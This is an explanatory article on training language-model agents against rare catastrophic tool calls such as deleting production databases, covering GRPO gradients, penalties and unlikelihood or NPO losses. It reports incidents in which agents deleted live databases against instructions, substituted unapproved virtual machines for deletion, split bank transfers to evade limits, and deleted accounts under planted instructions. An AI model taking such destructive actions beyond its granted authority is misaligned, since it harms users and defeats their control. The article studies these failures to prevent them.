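# Training agents on catastrophic actions their own policy never samples

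## What is an agent's policy, and when does it never sample an action?

A language-model agent is a computer program in which a large language model chooses actions as well as words. The model only produces text, but software around it runs any commands in that text and feeds the results back to the model, so the text can change files, databases and bank accounts. Developers improve agents with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If an agent never tried to delete a customer database during training, it was never penalised for doing so, and it may still delete one once it handles millions of tasks. Developers can try to supply the missing penalty by training on examples the agent did not produce, but such examples create other problems.

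### How a model acts

An agent works in a loop. It starts with a context, which contains the developer's instructions, the user's request, a description of the available tools and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model reads the context and writes some reasoning, then a tool call, which is a structured command with arguments, such as `delete_file(path="/tmp/build.log")`. The software runs the call and adds the output, called the observation, to the context. The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or the software stops it. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of reasoning, tool calls and observations, regardless of who or what produced it.

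A catastrophic action is a tool call that causes severe harm that is hard or impossible to reverse. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent made a call that nearly met this definition at PocketOS, a small company that sells software to car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to the founder, Jer Crane, whose account appears in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, it deleted the company's production database (the live one that customers depend on) and the backups with a single call to Railway, the cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, reproduces the call, a command named `volumeDelete` that took the identifier of one storage volume as its argument. Railway's interface required no confirmation, and Railway kept the backups on the same volume as the data.

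Chandler (2026) reported in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless a user explicitly asked for them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the model generated a list of the rules it had broken. The list made headlines, but it is weak evidence about what produced the call. Railway later recovered the data. According to Tom's Hardware (2026), it also confirmed that its interface had run such deletions immediately, with no way to undo them, and it has since changed this. In July 2025, before the PocketOS incident, an agent made by Replit deleted a live database during a declared freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

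### The policy and its probabilities

Given a context, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) that could come next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats. The policy is the model viewed as a probability distribution over next tokens or next actions, given the context. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, matches these pieces to older reinforcement learning terms. The state is the prompt plus all the text generated so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. In the survey's account of plain text generation, all the randomness comes from the policy, because the next state is just the old one with a token added. An agent's context also grows by observations, which come from outside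 the model and which it may not have predicted.

It is often more convenient to treat an agent's whole tool call as one action. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. If a destructive command needs three unusual choices in a row, each with probability 0.01, the whole command has a probability of one in a million. Several different commands may also have the same effect, so the probability of "deleting the database" is the sum of the probabilities of all the commands that would delete it.

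For example, a user asks a coding agent to free disk space on a server, and the agent's policy divides its probability among four actions. The agent attempts this task 10,000 times in training and ten million times after release. These counts and the probabilities are invented.

| Action | Probability | Expected number in 10,000 training attempts | Expected number in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
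| Clean a cache | 0.90 | 9,000 | 9,000,000 |
| Ask the user | 0.09 | 900 | 900,000 |
| Delete a temporary folder | 0.009999 | about 100 | about 100,000 |
| Delete the production database | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 10 |

There is about a 1 percent chance that at least one of the 10,000 training attempts deletes the database. After release, the expected number of deletions is ten.

Ordinary training never brings an action's probability to exactly zero. A language model computes a raw score z for every token and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential of any finite number is positive, so every token has some probability, and so does every finite string of tokens. Zeros can still arise outside the softmax function, because computer arithmetic rounds extremely small values down, some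 sampling settings discard all but the most likely tokens, and a developer can withhold a tool altogether. An action that a sampling setting removes during training may become possible again under the settings of the released product.

### One round of training

Yang and colleagues describe two algorithms, PPO and GRPO, as dominant in current practice. GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is easier to follow. In each round, the current policy generates several complete attempts, called rollouts, at one task, which here is the full disk. Suppose there are eight rollouts, of which seven clean the cache and one asks the user what to remove. A grader then gives each rollout a reward, which is a single number. If the grader checks only whether enough space became free, the rollout that asked scores 0, as does one that cleaned a cache too small to free enough space. The other six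 score 1.

The algorithm next computes each rollout's advantage, which is its score minus a baseline. PPO usually gets the baseline from a second model that learns to predict rewards. GRPO uses the group's average score, here 0.75, so the six successes each have an advantage of +0.25 and the two failures each have one of −0.75. Standard GRPO also divides the advantages by the spread of the group's scores. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the tokens in rollouts with positive advantages and lower it for those with negative advantages. The updated policy generates a new group, and the process repeats over many tasks.

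In this round, the rollout that asked the user counts as a failure because the disk was still full at the end, so a poorly designed grader trains the agent to ask less often. No rollout deleted the database, so the penalty the grader would have given that action, however severe, did not affect the calculation.

Training is on-policy when the data come from the current version of the model being trained, and off-policy when they come from another source, such as a different model, a person, an edited transcript or an older version of the same model. The boundary is less sharp in practice, because developers often make several updates from one batch of rollouts, and after the first update the batch comes from a slightly older policy. A trajectory in which a human engineer writes out the deletion of a production database is much further off-policy.

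### Three meanings of "never samples"

When people say that an agent never samples an action, they may mean that the action is too rare to appear within the training budget. In the table's example, the agent meets the relevant situation in training, but the action has such a small probability there that training ends before the agent takes it. More attempts would eventually produce the action, but a 95 percent chance of seeing one deletion requires about three million rollouts of this single task.

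They may instead mean that the situation that provokes the action is missing from training. A policy assigns probabilities to actions in a given context, so an action with a probability of one in a million in one context can be common in another. Suppose every training server had a large cache to clear, but a customer's server has an empty cache, no temporary folder and one big directory misleadingly named `db_old_copy`, which the production system still uses. The agent might delete that directory with probability 0.2, and three million more rollouts on the training servers would not reveal this.

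OpenAI met a problem of this type in its coding agent, Codex, when it observed that the models were more likely to attempt destructive actions after coming across edits that a user had made while the agent was working. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it therefore added a simulated user who made conflicting edits during reinforcement learning rollouts, and it rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. This created new situations in which the agent's own attempts could supply the training signal. A later fault may have had a similar cause. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, on reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most commonly, the user had given the agent full access without a sandbox (an isolated area that limits what a program can touch), and the model tried to redefine the variable `$HOME` to create a temporary directory, then deleted the real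 home directory by mistake. Sottiaux does not say whether training had included that combination.

The last possibility is that earlier training has already suppressed the action. For example, a model might have deleted databases in one attempt out of a hundred before safety training reduced the rate to one in a million. Its rollouts now look the same as those of a model that never had the tendency. Its later behaviour may still differ, because further training on other tasks changes the same weights, and the rollouts from that training don't show whether the suppression still holds. Suppression can also be partial. OpenAI used to add cautious prompts to keep its models from overwriting users' work, but it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid doing so instead. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports an avoidance score of 0.83 for the flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a test that plants user changes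 in the agent's workspace, compared with 0.88 for its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

We can't tell from Crane's account which of these conditions held at PocketOS, because it covers the agent's use and not its training. The distinction still matters to developers because each condition calls for a different response. Extra rollouts help when the action is merely rare, new environments help when the situation is missing from training, and a suppressed action calls for a way to check that it stays suppressed.

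### Unsafe requests and unsafe actions

Much of the safety training that developers built for chatbots teaches the model to refuse unsafe requests, such as a request for instructions to make a weapon. But an agent can also do harm while carrying out a harmless request, such as freeing disk space, if it chooses a dangerous tool call. An agent that refused such requests would be useless. According to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.3-Codex, "clean the folder" can mask `rm -rf`, a command that deletes a directory and everything inside it without asking for confirmation. Depending on the path it is given, the command can be routine or can destroy the business.

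Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, put this in terms of authority. Let A be the authority that the user granted and auth(a) the authority that action a exercises. The action is over-privileged when auth(a) is not contained in A. Refusal is the extreme case in which the agent has no scope to act, but the user normally wants the task done within the limits. Li and Zhao would score an agent separately on accomplishing the task, staying within its authority and resisting instructions planted by an attacker. OpenAI's test of overwriting shows why separate scores are useful. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 0.83 for leaving the user's changes alone, but 0.44 when it must also complete the task correctly.

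In one of OpenAI's internal cases, a harmful action differed from the permitted one only in its arguments. A user authorised the deletion of three named virtual machines. GPT-5.6 Sol could not find them where it looked, so it substituted three others without asking, killed the processes running there and forcibly removed working directories that may have contained unsaved work. OpenAI rates deleting cloud data without approval at severity 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, which covers behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It describes the rate of such behaviour as low, though higher than for GPT-5.5. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, the newer GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many higher-severity flags as Sol.

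A model that can state and apply a rule in conversation may still often break it when it calls tools. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) shows this by giving two older open models the same requests with and without tools. The requests involved a simulated bank that limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting larger sums. Without tools, Llama 3.1 never gave an answer that broke the rules. With a transfer tool, it broke them in 63 percent of plain requests and 85 percent of requests that described the transfer ambiguously, for instance as an internal correction. In one example, the model refused in text to move $2,000 but made two $1,000 transfers when it had the tool. The comparison is imperfect because a model without tools can only talk about a violation, and two models on one task are a small sample.

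Li and Zhao draw a much stronger conclusion, that training cannot make an agent's actions safe. They argue that the text the model reads does not contain the limits of the user's authority, so training can only teach surface cues. As evidence, they cite a model trained to resist planted instructions that deleted user accounts in 78 percent of attacks phrased as routine testing. The original model, without this training, refused in those attacks. They propose a check outside the model that compares each call with an explicit list of permissions.

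The premise holds only in some cases. The PocketOS agent had an instruction against destructive commands, and the user of the virtual machines had named the three to delete. Both limits were in the context, so a better policy could have respected them. Where a limit exists only in a company's access rules or in an administrator's head, Li and Zhao are right that the model has no information about it, and an outside check has to enforce it. Such a check also helps when the policy fails for any other reason, because it blocks the call or, as with Railway's revised interface, makes the damage reversible. It does not change the probability that the agent attempts the call.

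## Why does on-policy reinforcement learning say nothing about an action that is never tried?

In on-policy reinforcement learning, each update to the model is a sum with one term per rollout, so an action that appears in no rollout contributes no term. Its probability can still change, because the probabilities must add up to one and the same weights produce all of them, but these changes do not depend on how much harm the action would do. Even with unlimited data, the training signal from the action would be weak, as a short derivation shows.

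### The push on one action

Take a single context and treat each tool call as one action a, with a raw score z(a), also called a logit, and a probability p(a) from the softmax function. If r(a) is the reward for action a, the policy's average reward is R = Σ p(b) r(b), summed over all actions b. Training moves each logit in the direction that raises R. A small increase in z(a) raises p(a) at the rate p(a)(1 − p(a)) and lowers every other p(b) at the rate p(a)p(b). Putting these rates into the sum gives

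∂R/∂z(a) = p(a) (1 − p(a)) r(a) − Σ p(a) p(b) r(b) = p(a) (r(a) − R),

where the middle sum runs over the actions other than a. The last bracket is the advantage of a, so the expected push on an action's logit is its advantage multiplied by its own probability. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, reach the same expression for policies whose actions have no features in common.

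Suppose the agent deletes the production database with probability 0.000001, the grader gives the deletion a reward of −100, and the average reward is near 1. The push on the deletion is then 0.000001 × (−100 − 1), or about −0.0001. In the same example, asking the user what to remove has a probability of 0.09 and a reward of 0, so the push on it is about −0.09. Even with exact gradients, training would discourage the question roughly 900 times as strongly as the deletion.

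The push also weakens as the deletion becomes less likely. With a step size of 1 on the logits and everything else held fixed, halving the deletion's probability would take about 9,900 updates, and each further halving would take twice as many updates as the one before.

### What a finite batch delivers

Nobody can compute that gradient exactly, because it sums over every possible tool call, so developers estimate it from rollouts. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets out a form of the algorithm that multiplies each rollout's advantage by the gradient of the rollout's log-probability, then averages the results over the group. For a softmax policy, a rollout with advantage A contributes A(1 − p(a)) to the gradient for the logit of a if it took action a, and −A p(a) if it took any other action, as *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy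 Gradient Methods* (2025) also derives.

In GRPO, the advantages within a group sum to zero. If no rollout took action a, each rollout contributes −A p(a) to the gradient on a's logit, so the contributions cancel and the gradient is exactly zero. In PPO, the advantages need not sum to zero, so the gradient can be nonzero, but it is proportional to p(a), here one in a million, and its sign is unrelated to the deletion.

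Almost no batch produces the expected push of −0.0001, because about one rollout in a million contributes a direct term of around −101 and the others contribute none. The chance that 100,000 rollouts include at least one deletion is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 9.5 percent, so about nine in ten training runs of that length would never penalise it. At the same rate, a billion uses after release would produce about 1,000 deletions.

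### How the probability moves anyway

An action's probability can change even when its logit doesn't, because softmax divides by a total that includes all the other actions. In the earlier round of eight rollouts on the full disk, six cleaned the cache successfully, one cleaned a cache that was too small and one asked the user. With a step size of 1 on the logits, that update would lower the probability of the deletion by about 7 percent. If cleaning the cache had failed all seven times and asking had succeeded, the update would raise it by about 9 percent. In each case, the probability of deleting the temporary folder would fall or rise by the same percentage.

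Shared weights have a less predictable effect. A language model has no separate logit for each tool call, so training can't adjust one call without affecting others. For a simplified policy that describes each action by a list of numerical features φ, Shang and colleagues show that the push on a is the sum of p(b) A(b) ⟨φ(a), φ(b)⟩ over all actions b. The last factor is large when a and b have similar features. Suppose deleting a temporary folder has a probability of 0.01, an advantage of +0.1 and a similarity of 0.5 to deleting the database. It then contributes an upward push of 0.0005 on the database deletion, which is five times as large as the deletion's own expected penalty and in the opposite direction. These numbers are invented, but an agent that often succeeds with routine deletions could plausibly face a similar imbalance.

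Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, measured such a side effect in Craftax, a game with 43 possible actions. The action "descend" works only on a staircase. Early in training, the agent mostly tried it elsewhere, where it did nothing, and learned to avoid it. The probability of descending when on a staircase also fell, from about 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, although the agent needed the action to progress. These were game-playing networks trained from scratch, so the size of the effect may not carry over to language models, but the result shows that training in familiar situations can change an action's probability more than a hundredfold in situations the agent has hardly visited. The side effect suppressed a useful action here, and a developer can't control whether it will suppress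 a catastrophic one.

### Why a larger penalty does not help

Changing the reward for a deletion from −100 to −10,000 makes the expected push a hundred times stronger, at −0.01. But in nine runs out of ten the agent never samples a deletion, so the larger penalty has no effect.

When a rollout does delete something, GRPO's normalisation removes most of the difference between that and a minor mistake. Suppose seven rollouts in a group of eight score 1, and the eighth deletes the database and scores D lower. Its score is 7D/8 below the group's average, and the standard deviation of the eight scores is √7·D/8. GRPO divides the first by the second, so D cancels and the advantage is −√7, or about −2.65. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation gets −2.47.) The advantage is the same whether the deletion scored −100 or −10,000. A rollout that scored 0.9 because it wasted a step would also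 get −2.65 if the other seven scored 1.

*TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves in general that as the penalty grows, the advantage of a single violation in a group of G rollouts approaches −√(G − 1). The penalty has no effect on a group without a violation. The paper also tests larger penalties on SafeTask, its set of 1,295 simulated office and engineering jobs. Every request is harmless, but in about 12 percent of attempts a hidden hazard, such as a scheduled job that still depends on an old table, makes the direct way to do the job irreversibly destructive. The table gives the percentage of hazardous attempts that ended in harm.

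| Training | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6 | 84.8 | 78.9 |
| GRPO | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.0 |
| GRPO, penalty × 4 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.3 |
| GRPO, penalty × 8 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 95.9 |
| TAP | 66.5 | 81.6 | 56.9 |

An eightfold penalty reduced harm by three to five points but still left every model more dangerous than before training. This is partly because Dong and colleagues kept only tasks on which acting directly earns more on average than checking first. Their method, TAP, which gives the worst rollouts in a group exponentially more weight, reduced harm in all three models. But bad rollouts were common, since each group of 32 attempts contained about four hazardous ones on average and the models usually caused harm in those. On two other benchmarks, the researchers raised the share of hazardous situations in training from 10 to 40 percent and reweighted the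 results to compensate. This helps when dangerous situations are rare, but does little if an agent in such a situation would still take the catastrophic action only one time in a million.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, normalise each signal separately and apply the weights afterwards. If a developer instead adds the penalty to the task reward and then normalises the total, both share one denominator, so changing the penalty's weight also changes the influence of every other signal. On a driving benchmark, separate normalisation raised the overall score from 0.743 to 0.774 in real scenes and from 0.436 to 0.516 in synthetic ones. However, Dong and colleagues found that a constrained version of GRPO still caused harm in 97 to 99 percent of SafeTask's hazardous attempts. Separate normalisation gives the weight its intended effect,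 at least for violations that occur, but if no rollout in the group breaks the rule, all the penalties are equal and the normalised penalty is still zero.

### When the agent does commit the violation

Penalties can work well on bad actions that the agent often takes. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, explain both the success and its limit through the variance of scores within a group. When all rollouts in a group score the same, every advantage is zero. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a prompt without a single correct rollout therefore contributes no gradient under GRPO and several related algorithms. Li and Shi point out that the same is true when every rollout succeeds. They write the reward as R = O + βΦ, where O is the outcome, Φ scores the steps taken on the way and β is a weight. The variance within the group is then

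Var(R) = Var(O) + β² Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(O, Φ).

If all rollouts fail or all succeed, only Var(Φ) is left, so the agent can learn only from differences in how the rollouts reached that outcome.

A program creates those differences by checking every action against fixed rules. It penalises the tokens of a forbidden action, such as calling a customer outside business hours, and gives credit for a required step, such as checking a precondition. The algorithm normalises these scores separately from the outcome reward.

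Li and Shi tried this on TerminalBench, where the agent types real shell commands in a container and the environment can flag destructive ones, such as `rm -rf` or dropping a database. Over five training runs of Qwen3-4B, agents trained on outcomes alone averaged 3.71 violations per episode, while those trained with the added penalty averaged 0.66. Their success rates were 12.2 and 9.7 percent respectively, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. The penalised agents also remained active, taking about 13 productive actions per episode, compared with about 4 for the others. But both groups succeeded too rarely to tell whether the penalty would reduce a capable agent's performance.

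In a theorem-proving experiment, Li and Shi penalised a 30-billion-parameter model for each proof step the checker rejected and gave it no reward for finishing. Success fell to essentially zero in all three runs, because the model could avoid penalties by attempting nothing. Adding a reward for progress prevented this in only one run out of three.

From these results they draw four design rules:

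- Penalise a specific action that a program can check, never a lack of progress.
- Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act.
- Pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant alternative.
- Make sure that the agent sometimes takes the compliant action in training, if necessary by adding a few scripted demonstrations, and that it cannot game the check.

For the agent with the full disk, this could mean a penalty for deleting a production volume, a reward for freeing space and another for inspecting a directory before removing it.

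All this assumes that some rollouts in a group contain the violation and others do not. Li and Shi call the penalty an always-reachable source of gradient, which is fair when there are several violations per episode. At one deletion per million attempts, only about one in 125,000 groups of eight rollouts contains a deletion. In the other groups, a rule against deletion gives every rollout the same score of zero, so the update is the same as it would be without the rule.

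Li and Shi's experiments include the opposite case, a good action that the agent never samples. To write to a protected file, the agent first had to read an access-control file and request access. Otherwise the write appeared to succeed but did nothing. The untrained model never read the access-control file, even when its prompt contained the rule, and every method that relied on rewards alone stayed at zero success. With one scripted demonstration, the agent reached perfect success on new tasks. The researchers knew something was wrong because the missing action caused the agent to fail, but an agent that never samples a catastrophic action can have a perfect training score.

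### Can such an action be ignored?

An action too rare to sample may also be too rare to matter to the training run itself, and Shang and colleagues give this view some support. They start two copies of a policy from the same point and train them on reward functions that differ only on a set of improbable outputs. They prove that the two policies stay close for a limited training time, even with exact gradients. Within that time, a grader that rewarded the deletion with +1 and one that punished it with −1 would produce nearly the same agent.

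The proof covers a simplified policy in a single context. It guarantees that the policies stay within a distance ε of each other only if the improbable outputs start with a total probability of at most 2ε / (Δ exp(10B²T)). Here Δ is the largest disagreement between the two rewards, B is the length of the longest feature vector and T is the training time. With Δ = 2, B = T = 1 and ε = 0.01, the limit is about 0.00000045, so a one-in-a-million action is too likely for the guarantee to apply. Doubling the training time lowers the limit to about two in a hundred billion. The bound is a worst case, and in real training the policies may stay close even when the improbable outputs start well above the limit.

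There is also an argument for leaving unsampled behaviour alone. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a local improvement that changes behaviour in the states the current model visits, and suggests that this helps explain why the model keeps its other abilities. A developer who forces a change elsewhere loses some of that protection.

But two policies can be very close by Shang and colleagues' measure and still differ in a way that matters. A policy that deletes the database once in a million attempts is only 0.000001 away from one that never does, but over a billion uses it would delete about 1,000 databases. How much the difference matters depends on the expected harm, which is the probability of the action multiplied by the number of uses and by the harm each time. If the expected harm is small, the developer can reasonably ignore the action.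 This is usually true of deleting the wrong temporary file, and it might be true of deleting a database that the company can restore in minutes.

The probability in that product must be the probability of a deletion in the situations users will create, and it must stay low if the developer trains the model further. Training rollouts put only a loose limit on it. If 100,000 of them contain no deletion, the developer can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 3 in 100,000, which could still mean up to about 30,000 deletions in a billion uses. Even that limit applies only to tasks like those in training, not to the customer's server with the misleadingly named directory.

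## What happens when a loss directly lowers the probability of a bad action?

A developer can train against a database deletion that the agent has never tried. The developer writes out the deletion, computes the probability p that the model gives it, and adjusts the weights to lower p. This requires a loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible. Every update that includes the written example then contains a term for the deletion. The size of that term is hard to get right, because one common loss hardly lowers p when the action is rare, and another lowers it so strongly that the agent's ordinary behaviour changes too.

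### Three losses that need no sampling

The unlikelihood loss is −log(1 − p). It is close to zero for an improbable action and grows without limit as p approaches 1. A developer can also minimise log p itself. This reverses ordinary language-model training, which raises log p for text the model should imitate, and researchers usually call it gradient ascent. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the third loss, NPO, to make models forget parts of their training data. NPO compares p with p_ref, the probability under a reference model, a frozen copy from before this training. A positive setting β controls how quickly the penalty fades.

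A training step lowers the bad action's logit by the step size times the loss's gradient on that logit. This gradient is the loss's derivative with respect to the action's probability p, multiplied by p(1 − p), the rate at which p changes with the logit. The derivative of −log(1 − p) is 1/(1 − p), so its gradient on the logit is p. The derivative of log p is 1/p, so its gradient is 1 − p. NPO multiplies the gradient of log p by a weight, w = 2p^β / (p^β + p_ref^β).

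| Loss | Formula | Gradient on the bad action's logit | Value at p = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood | −log(1 − p) | p | 0.000001 |
| Minimising log p | log p | 1 − p | 0.999999 |
| NPO | (2/β) log(1 + (p/p_ref)^β) | w(1 − p) | 0.999999 at first, then less |

The unlikelihood push is as large as the expected push from reinforcement learning when the deletion scores one point below average. It applies at every update instead of once in a million attempts, but it is so small that halving the deletion's probability in the disk-space example would take roughly 550,000 updates with a step size of 1 on the logits.

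Minimising log p has the opposite problem because its gradient with respect to the action's logit stays close to 1 however rare the action becomes. The loss also has no lower bound, so training has no endpoint. Each update resembles the one reinforcement learning would make after sampling a rollout that deleted the database and received an advantage of −1.

Before the first NPO step, p equals p_ref, so w is 1 and the push is the same as for log p. The weight shrinks as p falls below p_ref. If one step cuts the deletion's probability to about a sixth, w drops to 0.27 with β = 1 but only to 0.91 with β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes plain minimisation of log p. The weight depends on how far the probability has fallen since training began, not on its starting value, so an action that was already one in a million still gets the full initial push.

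For a single action, the gradients of the three losses point in exactly the same direction. The unlikelihood gradient is the gradient of log p multiplied by p/(1 − p), and the NPO gradient is the gradient of log p multiplied by w. Each multiplier applies to every logit, not just the bad action's. The losses differ in how far they move the logits, so any side effect of moving in that direction occurs with all three, in proportion to how much they suppress the action.

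### Where the probability goes

Suppose the developer takes one step of size 1 on log p of the database deletion. The gradient lowers the deletion's logit by almost 1 and raises every other logit by that action's own probability. "Clean a cache" gains 0.9, "ask the user" gains 0.09 and "delete a temporary folder" gains about 0.01. The softmax function then gives these probabilities:

| Action | Before | After one step |
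|---|---|---|
| Clean a cache | 90% | 95.3% |
| Ask the user | 9% | 4.2% |
| Delete a temporary folder | 1.0% | 0.43% |
| Delete the production database | 0.0001% | 0.000016% |

In ten million uses, the expected number of deletions falls from 10 to about 1.6. The agent also asks the user about 424,000 times instead of 900,000, although the training example contained nothing about asking. After five such steps, it would ask in fewer than one use in a thousand. Smaller steps don't help much, because ten steps of size 0.1 would still reduce asking to about 4 percent of uses.

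The deletion already had almost no probability, so the change comes from the other logits. The deletion's log-probability, log p, equals its logit minus the log of the sum of all the exponentiated logits, so training can lower log p by raising that sum. The quickest way is to raise the largest term, which belongs to the action the agent already prefers.

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls this the squeezing effect, a result from joint work with Sutherland. For a softmax model in a single context, a step against one response always lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely alternative. Other responses may rise or fall, depending on the distribution. When the penalised response is very rare and the steps are small, another response gains only if its probability exceeds the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. That sum is 0.818 here, so only cleaning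 the cache gains. Language models are often this confident about the next token, in which case nearly every alternative loses probability.

The effect is much weaker when the bad action is common than when the agent almost never takes it. Suppose the agent deleted the database half the time and divided the other half among the remaining actions in the same proportions as before. The same step would cut deletion from 50 to 28.6 percent and raise cleaning from 45 to 66.5 percent. Asking would barely change, from 4.5 to 4.4 percent, because the large amount of probability taken from deletion would make up for most of what asking would otherwise lose. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports a similar pattern in models that process images and text, where squeezing arises when the rejected answer is an "easy negative" to which the model already gives a low probability.

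Penalizing deletion squeezes probability toward the agent's most likely action. The user may not mind if that action is cleaning a cache, but the squeeze does harm if it makes a risky shortcut more common.

This arithmetic covers only one step, and a long training run could behave differently. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025, revised 2026). They collected responses from the fully trained model and checked, at points during training, whether the penalty's part of each update made those responses more likely. With NPO, it did throughout training, in Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. With PPO and GRPO, which also reward good responses, they found no such steady effect. With training on preference pairs, the effect appeared only late and only on prompts unlike the training data. The squeezing effect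 is therefore a good guide to training on bad examples alone, but a poorer one when good examples are mixed in. Training on pairs can still lower the probability of the chosen response, a problem called likelihood displacement.

### When the penalty does not stop

Zhang and colleagues show what happens when a developer keeps minimising log p, using TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters first learned the whole set and then had to forget some of the authors. The goal was a model statistically similar to one never trained on those authors.

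When the model had to forget 1 percent of the authors, gradient ascent came closest to this goal at its sixth step, then deteriorated sharply. In other runs the model's general ability soon dropped to zero and its answers became gibberish. Stopping early could avoid this, but the right moment varied between cases with no clear pattern. Zhang and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that the weights' distance from their starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

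When the model had to forget 10 percent of the authors, NPO combined with ordinary training on the material to keep was the only method that passed the statistical test and preserved most of the model's general ability. The ordinary training also improved the forgetting, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this training maintained the form of the answers while NPO removed the facts.

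These results are encouraging for NPO, but they come from a favourable case. The model had just learned the biographies, so the answers it had to forget started out likely. The squeezing effect is strongest when the action starts out unlikely, as a one-in-a-million deletion does, and NPO's first step offers no protection in that case.

### Why unlikelihood can still act on a tool call

So far the loss has applied to the whole deletion as one action, but the developer can also apply it to each token of the tool call. The developer feeds the model the text of the bad call and gets the probability of each token given the tokens before it. The model doesn't have to generate the call itself, so later tokens can have high probabilities even if the model would almost never generate the ones before them.

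Suppose the call is `delete_volume(id="prod-db")`, and treat it as three pieces with invented probabilities whose product is about one in a million.

| Piece | Probability given the text before it | Unlikelihood push | Push from minimising log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| `delete_volume` | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| `prod-db` | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Closing quotation mark and bracket | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

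One unlikelihood step of size 1 at each position lowers the probability of the whole call by roughly 2 percent, about 10,000 times the effect of the same loss applied to the call as a single action. Most of the reduction comes from the second piece of the call, where the model chooses which volume to delete. If the agent has already started to delete a volume, this training makes it slightly more likely to pick a different one.

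The loss has little effect on the first piece, where the agent decides to delete something, and pushes hardest on the punctuation. A model that learns to avoid closing brackets is not safer and may produce broken commands elsewhere, so developers may want to apply the loss to only some tokens. Minimising log p instead pushes mainly on the two real choices, but because both are rare, it also squeezes the alternatives at those positions.

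### What unlikelihood training was built for

*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the unlikelihood loss to stop language models from repeating themselves. When the baseline model always chose the most likely next token, 44.2 percent of the four-word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.6 percent in human text. The first version of the loss penalised tokens that had already occurred in the training passage, alongside ordinary training on the correct next token, and reduced repeats to 28.3 percent.

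A second version had the model write its own continuations and penalised the repeats in them. After 1,500 further updates, about half using this penalty and the rest using the first version's loss, repeats fell to 5.8 percent, or 1.3 percent with a search that compares several continuations. The model became only slightly worse at predicting text, and crowdworkers preferred its continuations to the baseline's in 82 percent of comparisons.

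This loss suits repetition well because a repeated token often has a high probability, and the push equals that probability. The largest gains also came from text the model had generated itself, so they support penalising a common fault on-policy but provide little evidence about a deletion that the model almost never produces.

Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021), in *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, reduced repetition further by adding reinforcement learning. They argued that negative examples can be hard to construct for some faults, such as toxicity scored by a separate classifier, and that a reward doesn't require them. The reverse is true of a catastrophic action such as a deletion, which is easy to write as a negative example but which the agent rarely samples.

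Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, later derived the gradient on every token and showed that unlikelihood raises the logits of irrelevant tokens, those that are neither correct nor penalised. An irrelevant token can still become less probable, because the logits of the likeliest tokens rise the most. In the combined loss that Welleck and colleagues used, with equal weights and one bad token, ordinary training lowers the logits of irrelevant tokens by more than unlikelihood raises them, unless the bad token's probability exceeds 0.5. This side effect therefore matters more for repetition than for rare actions.

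Jiang and colleagues also found that penalising several tokens at one position can raise the probability of one of them. Suppose a model gives two forbidden commands probabilities of 60 and 10 percent, and a harmless one 30 percent. A gradient step of size 1 on the summed unlikelihood losses lowers the first to about 37 percent but raises the second to about 11 percent. This could happen to a developer who penalises several commands for deleting a database when one of them is already likely.

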